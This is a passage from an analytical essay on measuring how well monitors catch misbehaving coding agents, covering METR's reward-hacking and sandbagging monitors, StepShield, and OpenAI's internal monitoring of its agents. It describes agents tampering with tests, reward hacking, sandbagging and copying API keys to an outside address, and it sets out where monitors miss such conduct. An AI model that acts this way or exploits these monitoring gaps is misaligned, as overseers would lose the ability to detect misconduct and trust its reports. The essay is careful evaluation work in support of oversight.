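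In Gabor and colleagues' own tests on contest problems, GPT-5 also missed 16.7% of the hacks but had a false positive rate of only 1%. The identical miss rates are probably a coincidence, since they come from three misses out of 18 and two out of 12. The lower false positive rate would make a large difference, because at a base rate of 2.3% it would give a precision of 66% (own calculation). Gabor and colleagues suggest that the false positive rates differ because METR's tasks were more complex. Their judge also read only the problem and the final code, so it had much less harmless material to flag by mistake than a monitor that reads a whole run.

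METR used a GPT-5 monitor again in November 2025, on 385 runs by OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers found that 14 were real hacks, a precision of 52%. Counting those 14 as failures lowered METR's estimate of the task length the model can complete half the time from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR does not report reviewing the other 358 runs, so the number of missed hacks is unknown. METR says the monitor caught 95% of known hacks by other models at a similar threshold. At that rate, the monitor would have missed about one hack in these runs, and at 87% about two (own calculation).

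In these two evaluations, the monitor's false positive rate was 4.6% on GPT-5's runs and 3.5% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's (own calculation for the second). Both are close to the 5% measured on MALT, where nearly all the benign runs came from two Claude models. This is some evidence that, at least for reward hacking, the monitor doesn't rely on the Claude models' style to recognise good runs.

The evidence on detecting sandbagging is less encouraging. METR ran a GPT-5 monitor on 51 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning. It flagged seven, all of which reviewers judged to be false alarms. If none of the other 44 contained sandbagging, the false positive rate was 14%, with a 95% range of 7% to 26% (own calculations). The threshold may have been lower than in the MALT test, and 20 of the transcripts came from scenarios about subverting oversight, which could look suspicious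 even when the agent behaves well. On MALT, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging, but all of the sandbagging examples came from a model with no reviewed benign runs.

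## StepShield: when a correct episode verdict rests on the wrong action

METR's figures for MALT count whole episodes, so a monitor gets credit for flagging a bad run even if it flagged the wrong action. Suppose one monitor flags action 21 of the leap-year run, where the agent tampers with the test, and another flags only action 6, where the agent reads the test file. The any-flag rule counts both as hits, much as per-patient scoring credits a radiologist who marked the wrong breast. But a reviewer who follows up the flag on action 6 finds an agent reading a file, and may close the case without looking at action 21.

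*StepShield* is a collection of coding-agent episodes first published in January 2026 and since revised. It marks the first bad step in every bad episode, so testers can tell these monitors apart.

### Pairs of episodes with a marked first bad step

The collection has 9,429 episodes, all written by language models. Each prompt specified a coding task and a length of 3 to 20 steps. For a bad episode, it also specified a kind of misconduct and the step where it should begin. The misconduct follows patterns from 127 incidents, some of which the researchers had seen in their own work. In one incident, an agent moving data between systems silently copied API keys (passwords for software services) to an outside address.

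Each bad episode in the main test has a good twin with the same task. A monitor that responds only to the task will flag both twins equally often, so the difference between its two flag rates shows how much the misconduct contributed to its flags. The model wrote each twin separately, so the two are not identical even before the misconduct. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs episodes more closely, using twins that share the same opening and differ in a single permission, recipient, action or fact about where something came from.

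The main results come from 108 bad and 108 good episodes, averaging 12.7 steps, that the team did not use to develop the monitors. The team tested a rule-based detector, which searches each step for suspicious patterns, and a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which reads each step and the five before it.

The early intervention rate is the share of detected bad episodes that the monitor flags within a three-step window that starts at the first bad step. It leaves out bad episodes the monitor missed, so multiplying it by recall gives the share of all bad episodes caught in time.

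| | Rule-based detector | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by episode | 86% | 95% |
| False positive rate by episode | 78% | 5.6% |
| Early intervention rate | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Share of all bad episodes caught in time | about 20% | 85% |

The rule-based detector had a recall of 86%, but it flagged 84 of the good episodes as well as 93 bad ones, a difference of only nine (own calculation). The timing of its flags was no better than chance. Flags placed at random would have had an early intervention rate of about 0.24, because the window covers three steps of a 12.7-step episode. Most of the detector's hits were probably false alarms that happened to fall in bad episodes. The any-flag rule counts such a flag as a hit even if it comes before the agent has done anything wrong.

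The first version of the paper had a similar flaw in its own measure. It counted any flag at or before the first bad step as early, so a monitor that flagged step one of every episode would have scored a perfect 1. It also reported an intervention gap, the average number of steps from the first bad step to the flag, and set the gap to zero if the flag came first, so a premature false alarm scored as well as a flag on the bad step itself.

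Two good monitors can also rank differently on recall and timing. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, recall was 88%, the early intervention rate was 0.97 and the false positive rate was 0.9%. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini caught 92 of the 108 bad episodes in time. The paper describes o4-mini's result as giving up recall for precision, but GPT-4.1-mini's eight extra detections all fell outside the window. GPT-4.1-mini also raised six false alarms, compared with one for o4-mini (own calculations). For a company that wants to stop misconduct as it happens, o4-mini did at least as well on this test, although a difference of five false alarms could be due to chance.

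### The same mistake in sensor data

Researchers who look for faults in sensor readings had already learned how much a lucky flag can raise a detector's score. Their point adjustment rule, mentioned earlier, treats a whole faulty stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it, on the reasoning that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector that found 20% of the faulty readings, with a precision of 75%, had an F1 of 0.32. Point adjustment raised its recall to 79%, its precision to 92% and its F1 to 0.85.

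Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), showed that a detector needs no skill to benefit. Suppose 5% of the readings are faulty, all in one stretch of 1,000. By the any-flag formula, a detector that flags 0.5% of readings at random will almost certainly flag at least one of them, and it then gets credit for all 1,000. It wrongly flags only 0.5% of the good readings, so its adjusted precision is about 91% and its F1 about 0.95 (own calculations).

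Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets. For every method, they used the threshold that gave the best result. The table shows F1 with and without point adjustment.

| Source of the readings | Random scores, adjusted | Best published method, adjusted | Random scores, unadjusted | Best published method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
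| Water treatment | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.81 |
| Water distribution | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
| Mars rover | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| Computer servers | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception is the server data, where faults are rarer and faulty stretches are short, averaging 90 readings. Without the adjustment, the best methods were far better than random on the two water datasets. On the rover data they were hardly better than flagging every reading, which would give an F1 of 0.19 (own calculation).

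Kim and colleagues proposed fixing this by giving credit for the whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. This is the same as point adjustment at K = 0 and ordinary scoring at K = 100. Since K is arbitrary, they suggest averaging F1 over all its values. On the water-treatment data, random scores then get 0.41 and a trained model gets 0.88. The fix held up well in Lyu's stress test, where a single random run came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 2% of series.

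The K% rule suits faults that last for hundreds of readings. It helps little with an agent that tampers with one test, because the misbehavior is a single action. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a different fix that transfers better. It counts a fault as detected only if the detector raises a flag within the first k readings of the fault, as *StepShield* does with steps. This makes it much harder for random guessing to score well, though the survey warns that precision can still be unreasonably high.

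Scoring agents by episode is less misleading than point adjustment in one respect, because it also counts false alarms by episode. A monitor that flags at random therefore gets a high false positive rate along with its high recall. Anyone who saw the rule-based detector's 78% false positive rate next to its 86% recall would have been suspicious. Episode scores mislead when a paper reports only recall.

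### How late is too late

A window of three steps is a compromise, because only some misconduct can be undone. If the leap-year agent tampers with the test at action 21, a flag at action 30 still leaves time to restore the test before anyone relies on the program, but the early intervention rate counts that flag as late. If an agent emails a confidential file, a flag two steps later counts as early, even though it comes too late to keep the file from getting out.

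The choice of window greatly changes the results. On a larger set of 639 pairs used during development, 34% of the judge's detections came at the first bad step, 59% within three steps and 91% within ten. If the first bad step is sending an email, only the 34% detected at that step would help, and only if the monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out.

In *StepSafe*, Gu and colleagues mark three points in a bad episode instead of one: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Their training rewards a monitor for letting the agent continue before the first point. From then until the rule is broken, the best response is to ask for clarification, and at the last preventable step only stopping the agent earns a reward. The emailed file and the doctored test would get different windows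 under this scheme. But the paper's headline evaluation returns to the any-flag rule and summarises each monitor by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J penalises false alarms in good episodes but still counts a premature flag in a bad episode as a hit.

People may disagree about where gradual misconduct begins. *StepShield*'s reviewers agreed well on the first bad step, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was probably higher than it would otherwise have been, because the prompts had told the model where to start misbehaving. The annotation guidelines in the first version also said to mark an ambiguous step as harmless and, if a later step resolved the ambiguity, to mark that later step as the first bad one. A monitor that correctly became suspicious at the ambiguous step would then count as flagging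 too early. Three security engineers who read 100 bad episodes step by step reached an early intervention rate of 0.92 as a group, so even careful human readers sometimes missed the window.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem of late flags by withholding the bad action from the monitor. Its episodes are written plans in five areas, including academic work and cybersecurity, and half of them lead to something unethical. The monitor sees some or all of the steps before the first overtly unethical one and has to predict how the plan will end. In one example, a professor sets up a fair-looking central review of grades and later uses it to raise the marks of chosen students.

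Early warning of this kind is hard. In the academic plans, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.85 when it saw every step before the misconduct, but only 0.18 when it saw just the first 40% of those steps. Even a correct detection doesn't show that the monitor noticed the right thing, because it only has to give one verdict on the partial plan, not identify the suspicious step.

### From a balanced test to rare misconduct

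Half of *StepShield*'s held-out episodes are bad, and on that set 94% of the judge's flags were right. Precision would fall to 60% at the 8.1% base rate of the paper's larger test set, and to 1.7% at a base rate of 0.1% (own calculation).

The 8.1% base rate that the paper presents as realistic is the share of bad episodes in a set of 7,935 (639 were bad). *PreAct-Bench* assumes 8%, based on studies of how often people send malicious requests to chatbots. It acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but uses it as the closest substitute available, so the agreement between the two papers isn't evidence that either is right. METR found reward hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs, on tasks with scores an agent could game. Stealing data and hiding programs on a company's computers, which are among *StepShield*'s categories, are presumably rarer in ordinary work. At a base rate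 of 1%, the judge's precision would be 15% (own calculation).

The 60% precision estimate is uncertain because the judge's false positive rate comes from six false alarms in 108 good episodes. The 95% range for that rate is roughly 2% to 12%, which puts precision between about 40% and 80% at the 8.1% base rate (own calculations).

The false positive rate also depends on episode length. A rate of 5.6% over 12.7 steps corresponds to about 0.45% per step if errors are independent. Over 200 steps, the same judge would flag about 60% of good episodes, and its precision at a base rate of 8.1% would fall to about 12% (own calculations).

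False alarms would also lower timing scores. If the misconduct began at step 100, the judge would already have raised a false alarm in 36% of bad episodes. If only the first flag counted, the early intervention rate could then be no higher than 0.64, even if the judge caught every bad action immediately (own calculations). A fairer way to score long episodes would be to check whether any flag falls inside the window and separately report how many false flags came before it.

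### Scores that move with the base rate

Papers often compress a monitor's results into one number. F1 depends on the base rate because it includes precision. With b as the base rate,

F1 = 2b × TPR / [b(1 + TPR) + (1 − b) × FPR].

The main alternative is the g-mean, the square root of TPR × TNR, where the true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR. Some papers report g-mean squared, which is just TPR × TNR. That product is the chance that a monitor correctly judges both a randomly drawn bad unit and a randomly drawn good one. Like TPR and TNR, the score does not change with the base rate.

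Guan and colleagues at OpenAI chose the g-mean for *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which studies how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. A blog post, *CoT monitorability*, explains the argument with five imaginary models that differ only in how often they misbehave, from 90% of the time down to 1%. For each model, a monitor catches 99% of the bad behaviour and clears 99% of the good. F1 is 0.99 for the worst-behaved model and much lower for the best-behaved one, so a reader might conclude that the safest model is the hardest to monitor. The g-mean is 0.99 for all five. The post gives the best-behaved model's F1 as 0.33, but the post's formula gives 0.66 (own calculation), which is still low enough to support the argument.

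Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also use g-mean squared to track how readable a model's reasoning becomes during training. They plant hints in questions and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a hint influenced the answer. They exclude tests where the hints changed fewer than 5% of the answers. Even a score that doesn't depend on the base rate needs enough positive cases to measure the true positive rate.

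On balanced tests, F1 also gives a monitor that flags everything a score of 0.67, since recall is 100% and precision is 50%. In *PreAct-Bench*, the small model Gemma3-4B flagged every cybersecurity plan and got this score. Qwen3-4B caught 35% of the bad plans and flagged no good ones, but its F1 was 0.52. Ranking by F1 would put Gemma3-4B first, even though its flags don't distinguish bad plans from good ones. The g-mean squared score is 0 for Gemma3-4B and 0.35 for Qwen3-4B (own calculation).

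The post also gives the main objection to the g-mean, that it hides the balance between misses and false alarms. A monitor with a TPR of 64% and a TNR of 100% has a g-mean of 0.8, and so does one with 80% for both. The post's concern is that the first monitor misses 36% of misbehaviour. When misbehaviour is rare, the second is likely to cause more trouble. If 100 of 10,000 episodes are bad, the first catches 64 with no false alarms, while the second catches 80 but raises 1,980 false alarms (own calculation).

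*StepShield*'s monitors show how the choice of score can change a ranking (own calculations from the published rates).

| | Rule-based detector | GPT-4.1-mini judge | o4-mini judge | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-mean squared | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0 |
| F1, half the episodes bad | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| F1, 8.1% bad | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| F1, 0.1% bad | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
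| Precision, 8.1% bad | 9% | 60% | 89% | 8.1% |
| Precision, 0.1% bad | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini scores slightly higher on the g-mean and the balanced F1 because it has higher recall. At realistic base rates, o4-mini scores much higher on F1 and precision because it raises fewer false alarms. The g-mean suits Guan and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A company choosing a monitor for its own agents has to factor in a base rate, and for that it needs the two error rates separately. None of the scores in the table accounts for timing.

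### The same judge on the development pairs

The projections assume that the judge's error rates would hold on other episodes. *StepShield*'s own appendix gives a strong reason for doubt.

| | Held-out test, 108 pairs | Development set, 639 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's recall | 95% | 62% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Judge's early intervention rate | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Rule-based detector's false positive rate | 78% | 18.6% |

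Both sets contain generated episodes in matched pairs, yet the monitor that raises more false alarms on one set raises fewer on the other. At a base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision would be 13% rather than 60% if it had the same rates as on the development set (own calculation).

The researchers attribute this to the good episodes in the development set, which came from the same templates they had used to write the detection rules. They say this made the episodes artificially easy for the rule-based detector and artificially hard for the judge. The explanation is convincing for the detector, since people naturally write rules that don't fire on the examples in front of them. It is less clear why the templates would mislead the judge, a language model that had no part in writing the rules. Matching each bad episode with a good one on the same task does not show which good episodes resemble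 real work.

The early intervention rates in the ablation tables, where the team varied one setting at a time, mostly come from the development set, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.89. They also changed between versions of the paper. The first version reported that the judge's early intervention rate barely depended on its instructions, ranging from 0.57 to 0.59. The revision reports 0.38 with minimal instructions and 0.59 with detailed ones. The 0.59 appears in both versions, but the first divided by all bad episodes and the revision divides by detected ones. With a recall of 62%, the share of bad episodes caught in time would be 59% under the first definition and about 37% under the second (own calculation).

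The gap between the rule-based detector and the judge on the held-out test is too large for these problems to explain, and the detector's chance-level timing fits its very high false positive rate. The 85% caught in time is much less reliable as a forecast, because it comes from short episodes that a language model wrote to specification, with one planted offence in each bad episode. Real agents work for far longer, and no one sets in advance the step at which they start misbehaving.

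## OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents: alerts in daily use

OpenAI runs a monitor, announced in March 2026, on the coding agents its staff use every day. Most episodes are ordinary work, and nobody has decided in advance which will be bad. After an episode ends, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time of the announcement) reads everything the agent saw and did, including its private reasoning, and assigns a severity. People then review the more serious cases.

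In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of episodes. About 1,000 raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None raised an alert at the highest severity. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. At that rate, about 10,000 of every 10 million episodes go unmonitored, which is ten times the number of moderate alerts in the whole five months (own calculation).

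### One alert in 10,000 episodes

If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, at most about one episode in 10,000 raised a moderate alert. Even if every alert was false, the false positive rate at that severity was no higher than 0.01%. At a false positive rate of 5%, which METR chose to suit its own review capacity, a monitor would raise 500,000 false alerts on 10 million good episodes, or about 3,300 a day. OpenAI's monitor raised seven a day. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing 3,300 alerts takes more than 800 hours, while reviewing seven takes less than two (own calculations).

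Any monitor can produce few alerts if its threshold is high enough, so the low rate is hard to interpret without the recall at that threshold. METR's best reward-hacking monitor caught 87% of known hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. If its scores follow the bell curves fitted to METR's figures earlier, its recall at a false positive rate of 0.01% would be about 53% (own calculation). This is a long extrapolation, since MALT has too few reviewed benign runs to measure a rate that low.

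OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of low-severity flags. The monitor might have flagged 5% of episodes as mildly suspicious and 0.01% as moderately so, or hardly any at either level. In the first case, much of the real misconduct could be among the low-severity flags, which no person reads.

The announcement also doesn't give the share of alerts that reviewers confirmed, and the deliberate tests make that share hard to guess. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests, 100 from real misconduct and 300 from honest work. Precision would be 70% if the tests counted as hits but 25% if they were excluded, and the lower figure is the one that matters to someone reviewing ordinary traffic (own calculations from invented numbers).

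OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment among the company's measures of how well its models behave. A change in the share of episodes that raise an alert is also hard to interpret, because that share depends on the base rate of misconduct as well as on the monitor's false positive and false negative rates. If misconduct became twice as common while recall fell from 80% to 40%, the number of alerts would stay almost the same (own calculation). A new model that misbehaves in unfamiliar ways could cause both changes at once.

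### What employees noticed

OpenAI's main evidence on recall was that the monitor had flagged every problem employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. These reports provide some check on recall because they came from outside the monitor. But employees can report only what they notice, and they are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test the agent quietly weakened.

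Suppose 1,000 episodes contain misconduct. The misconduct is conspicuous in 200 of them, so employees report one in ten of these and the monitor catches 99%. It is quiet in the other 800, so employees report none and the monitor catches 30%. The monitor then has an 82% chance of having flagged all 20 episodes that employees report, but its recall over all 1,000 is 44% (own calculation from invented numbers).

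If the 20 reports were a random sample of misconduct, a perfect score would put recall above 86% with 95% confidence (own calculation). More reports would narrow that range but would not correct for the kinds of misconduct that employees overlook. The severity the monitor gave the reported episodes also matters, because a low-severity flag would count as a catch even if no reviewer ever opened it.

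OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built a new monitor that follows the whole episode as it develops instead of judging single actions. It then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

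These situations were also a selected set, because they included only failures that someone had noticed. The reruns didn't always reproduce the same misbehaviour, so the old and new safeguards may not have been tested on quite the same cases. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Users who want their work finished have some reason to call even a correct alarm false, so a count of their dismissals would be an unreliable measure of precision.

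### No alerts at the highest severity

If each episode has the same small chance p of raising a top-severity alert, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no top-severity alerts in 10 million episodes, the 95% upper limit on their rate is therefore about 3 in 10 million.

The limit applies to alerts. Dividing it by the monitor's recall for events of that severity gives a limit on the events themselves. With 100% recall, seeing no alerts in 10 million episodes is consistent with up to three such events. With 10% recall the limit is 30 events, and with 1% it is 300. If the monitor can't recognise the worst misconduct at all, there is no limit (own calculations). Ordinary traffic can't be used to measure this recall, because it contains no known cases of that severity.

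The monitor could also have underrated a grave event and placed it among the 1,000 moderate alerts. Reviewers could correct the rating, so this error is less worrying than raising no alert.

The rule of three also treats the episodes as independent, but they came from a few models and a few thousand staff at most. Ten million quiet episodes from one set of models are much weaker evidence about the next model, as the long-running model showed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A report may cover one episode or many, so the count of six doesn't give a rate per episode.

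### Reading the episodes nobody flagged

To measure what the monitor misses, people have to read a random sample of unflagged episodes. The March announcement reported no such check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company's evaluations of its monitoring now include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such audits also supply the data needed to correct recall for partial verification.

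By the rule of three, reviewers have to read about 3,000 unflagged episodes and find no bad ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. The table assumes 10 million unflagged episodes and 15 minutes of reading for each one sampled (own calculations).

| Rate of missed misconduct to rule out | Episodes to read if none is bad | Episodes to read if one is bad | Reading time if none is bad | Missed episodes still possible |
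|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 750 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 7,500 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 240,000 | 380,000 | 60,000 hours | 125 |

A limit of one in 1,000 still allows 10,000 missed episodes. If 500 of OpenAI's moderate alerts were genuine (an invented figure), recall could be as low as 5%. A limit of one in 10,000 would guarantee recall of at least 33%. Guaranteeing 80% would require reviewing the 240,000 episodes in the last row, which would take one person more than 30 years of working time (own calculations).

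The sample also has to be larger if reviewers miss bad episodes, and twice as large if they miss half of them. A clean result is likely only when the true rate is well below the limit. If one unflagged episode in 2,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of containing at least one bad episode (own calculation).

Sampling low-severity flags more heavily helps reviewers estimate how much misconduct the monitor underrated, but they learn very little about misconduct it didn't flag. Suppose the monitor missed 1,000 bad episodes, of which 900 are among 100,000 low-severity flags and 100 are among 9.9 million episodes with no flag. Reviewers who read 3,000 of the low-severity flags would find about 27 bad episodes and could estimate that the group contains between about 600 and 1,300. If they also read 3,000 of the unflagged episodes, they would probably find no bad ones and could rule out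 only totals above about 9,900 in that group (own calculations from invented numbers).

### How many alarms in a queue are false

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted the false alarms that published safety monitors raise on benchmarks of agent episodes. In their four main combinations of benchmark and monitor, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false. They later added a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

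| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG1.5-Qwen3.5-2B | 56 | 30 | 54% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 58% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 269 | 122 | 45% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 2,427 | 213 | 9% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian | 1,627 | 425 | 26% |

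Two of the monitors were tested on two benchmarks, and the share of their alarms that were false differed greatly between benchmarks. For the 4B version of AgentDoG, it was 45% on TraceSafe and 9% on Agent-SafetyBench. This share depends on the base rate of bad episodes, so a difference in base rates could explain the whole gap. If the monitor's error rates were the same on both benchmarks and half the TraceSafe episodes were bad, about 90% of the Agent-SafetyBench episodes would have to be bad (own calculation). The kinds of episodes probably differed too. Even within Agent-SafetyBench, 54% of alarms about unsafe information or misinformation were false, compared with 9% of alarms about physical harm (own calculation).

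None of these shares can be applied to OpenAI's queue. Under the same assumption about TraceSafe, AgentDoG would raise about 82 false alarms for every true one if only one episode in 100 were bad (own calculation). But ordinary coding work may be much easier to clear than benchmark episodes, which would lower that ratio.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model behind the March monitor, shows how much violation rates can differ between a test set and real traffic. The model broke OpenAI's harassment policy 21% of the time on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, but 0.047% of the time on a sample resembling real traffic. A monitor that caught 90% of these violations and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies would have a precision of 96% on the first set and 4% on the second (own calculations). The 0.047% is itself uncertain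 because a program labelled the replies. If it wrongly labelled one acceptable reply in 2,000 as a violation, those errors alone could account for the whole figure.

An alarm can also count as false on a technicality. In one system card test, a monitor read the model's reasoning about health questions that came with a planted hint. OpenAI checked the supposed false positives by hand and found that the model had clearly discussed using the hint, which is what the monitor had flagged. These flags counted as false because the hint had not made the diagnosis more accurate.

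Yan and colleagues found that true and false alarms were mixed throughout the score order, so starting with the highest scores is unlikely to save reviewers time. They looked at the fifth of each queue that the monitor rated least risky, a total of 104 alarms across the four main combinations. Fifty of these were false, compared with about 49 expected from choosing alarms at random (own calculation).

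The monitors may still be useful despite this. Thresholding on the score already removes the good episodes that are easiest to recognise, so those left in the queue look like bad ones and the score separates the two less well. If a monitor's scores follow the xᵏ rule from the derivation of AUC by episode and its overall AUC is 0.96, its AUC among the episodes that score above its 5% false positive threshold is only 0.60 (own calculation).

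Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to put likely false alarms first, using 40 episodes per combination, all known to be safe and none of which had raised an alarm. The first fifth of the queue, 104 alarms, then contained 65 false alarms instead of 50. Dismissing those 104 alarms unread would raise the share of genuine alarms among the rest from 53% to 57%, but would also discard 39 of the 271 genuine alarms (own calculations). Yan and colleagues intend the ranking to set the order of review, not to remove alarms.

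### Monitors in stages

OpenAI has since replaced the single reading with several stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. The new system starts with probes, like those built for Gemini, which run at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. By October, OpenAI was describing four layers: the probes, a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the results.

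Monitoring in stages can reduce a large number of flags to a manageable one. If each of three stages passed on 5% of the good episodes it received, 10 million would become 500,000, then 25,000 and finally 1,250. If each stage also passed on 90% of the bad episodes, overall recall would be 73% (own calculations, assuming independent errors). In practice, later stages receive the good episodes that earlier stages wrongly flagged, so they will probably pass on more than 5% of them.

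Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a second check of alarms can be weak. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rejudge all 510 alarms from the four main combinations. Of the 27 alarms it rated safest, 18 were false, compared with 12 when alarms were ranked by the monitors' own scores. Over the first fifth of the queue, it found 50 false alarms, no more than the monitors' scores did. A stronger model would probably do better.

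The first stage makes a decision at every token, so a long episode has many chances for error. If errors were independent, escalating only 5% of good 100,000-token episodes would require a false positive rate of about one in two million tokens (own calculation). Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real requirement is probably less strict.

A false alarm is also more disruptive than it was in March, when the monitor read episodes that had already ended. The new system pages three teams when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That activity may be a whole training run, which is a larger unit than an episode. If a run contained 100,000 episodes and each had a one in 10,000 chance of a false critical alert, at least one such alert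 would be almost certain. At 3 in 10 million, the upper limit on top-severity alerts in the March figures, the chance would be 3% (own calculations, with an invented run length).

### Counting by account

OpenAI uses a still larger unit, the account, when it looks for customers who misuse its models for cyberattacks. The system card describes a fast classifier that picks out content related to cybersecurity, followed by a reasoning model that decides how dangerous a response is and whether the user may see it. On some services, OpenAI also blocks single messages. Accounts that collect enough flags get a deeper automated analysis and, in some cases, review by a person.

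Grouping flags by account changes the number of alerts and their precision by amounts that depend on how many flags an account needs to trigger an alert. Suppose 10,000 accounts each hold 1,000 conversations. Ten accounts belong to attackers, and each has 20 harmful conversations, of which the monitor flags 80%. It also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The last column also assumes that 50 of the honest accounts belong to security firms, whose legitimate work the monitor flags in 5% of conversations (own calculations from invented numbers).

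| What counts as one alert | Alerts | Precision | Precision with 50 security firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged conversation | 10,160 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Each account with at least one flag | 6,330 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Each account with at least five flags | 47 | 21% | 10% |
| Each account with at least eight flags | 10 | 99% | 17% |

With a threshold of one flag, grouping flags by account makes precision ten times worse, because nearly two thirds of honest accounts get at least one false flag. Raising the threshold to eight clears almost all of these accounts if false flags are spread evenly, but it doesn't clear the security firms, which get about 50 each.

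OpenAI calls enforcement by account "relatively coarse-grained" and expects the monitoring to flag some valuable work. The company runs a programme that gives defenders access after verifying their identity. In the example, exempting the 50 firms would restore precision to 99% if none of them were attackers.

Large accounts cause a similar problem to long episodes. An honest company with 10,000 conversations would average ten false flags and have a 78% chance of reaching the threshold of eight (own calculation). OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each of their users, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. If the 10,000 conversations came from 1,000 people with ten each, almost no honest user would reach eight flags. But someone who made only five harmful requests would not reach eight either, so smaller units need a lower threshold.

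OpenAI could group its internal alerts the same way, with each employee as the unit. If three testers had set off 600 of the 1,000 moderate alerts, those 600 would become three cases, which a reviewer could set aside together. Repeated alerts from one employee's agent running the same harmless script would also become one case instead of dozens. But an employee may run thousands of episodes, so a single serious flag should still reach a reviewer on its own, whatever that employee's total.
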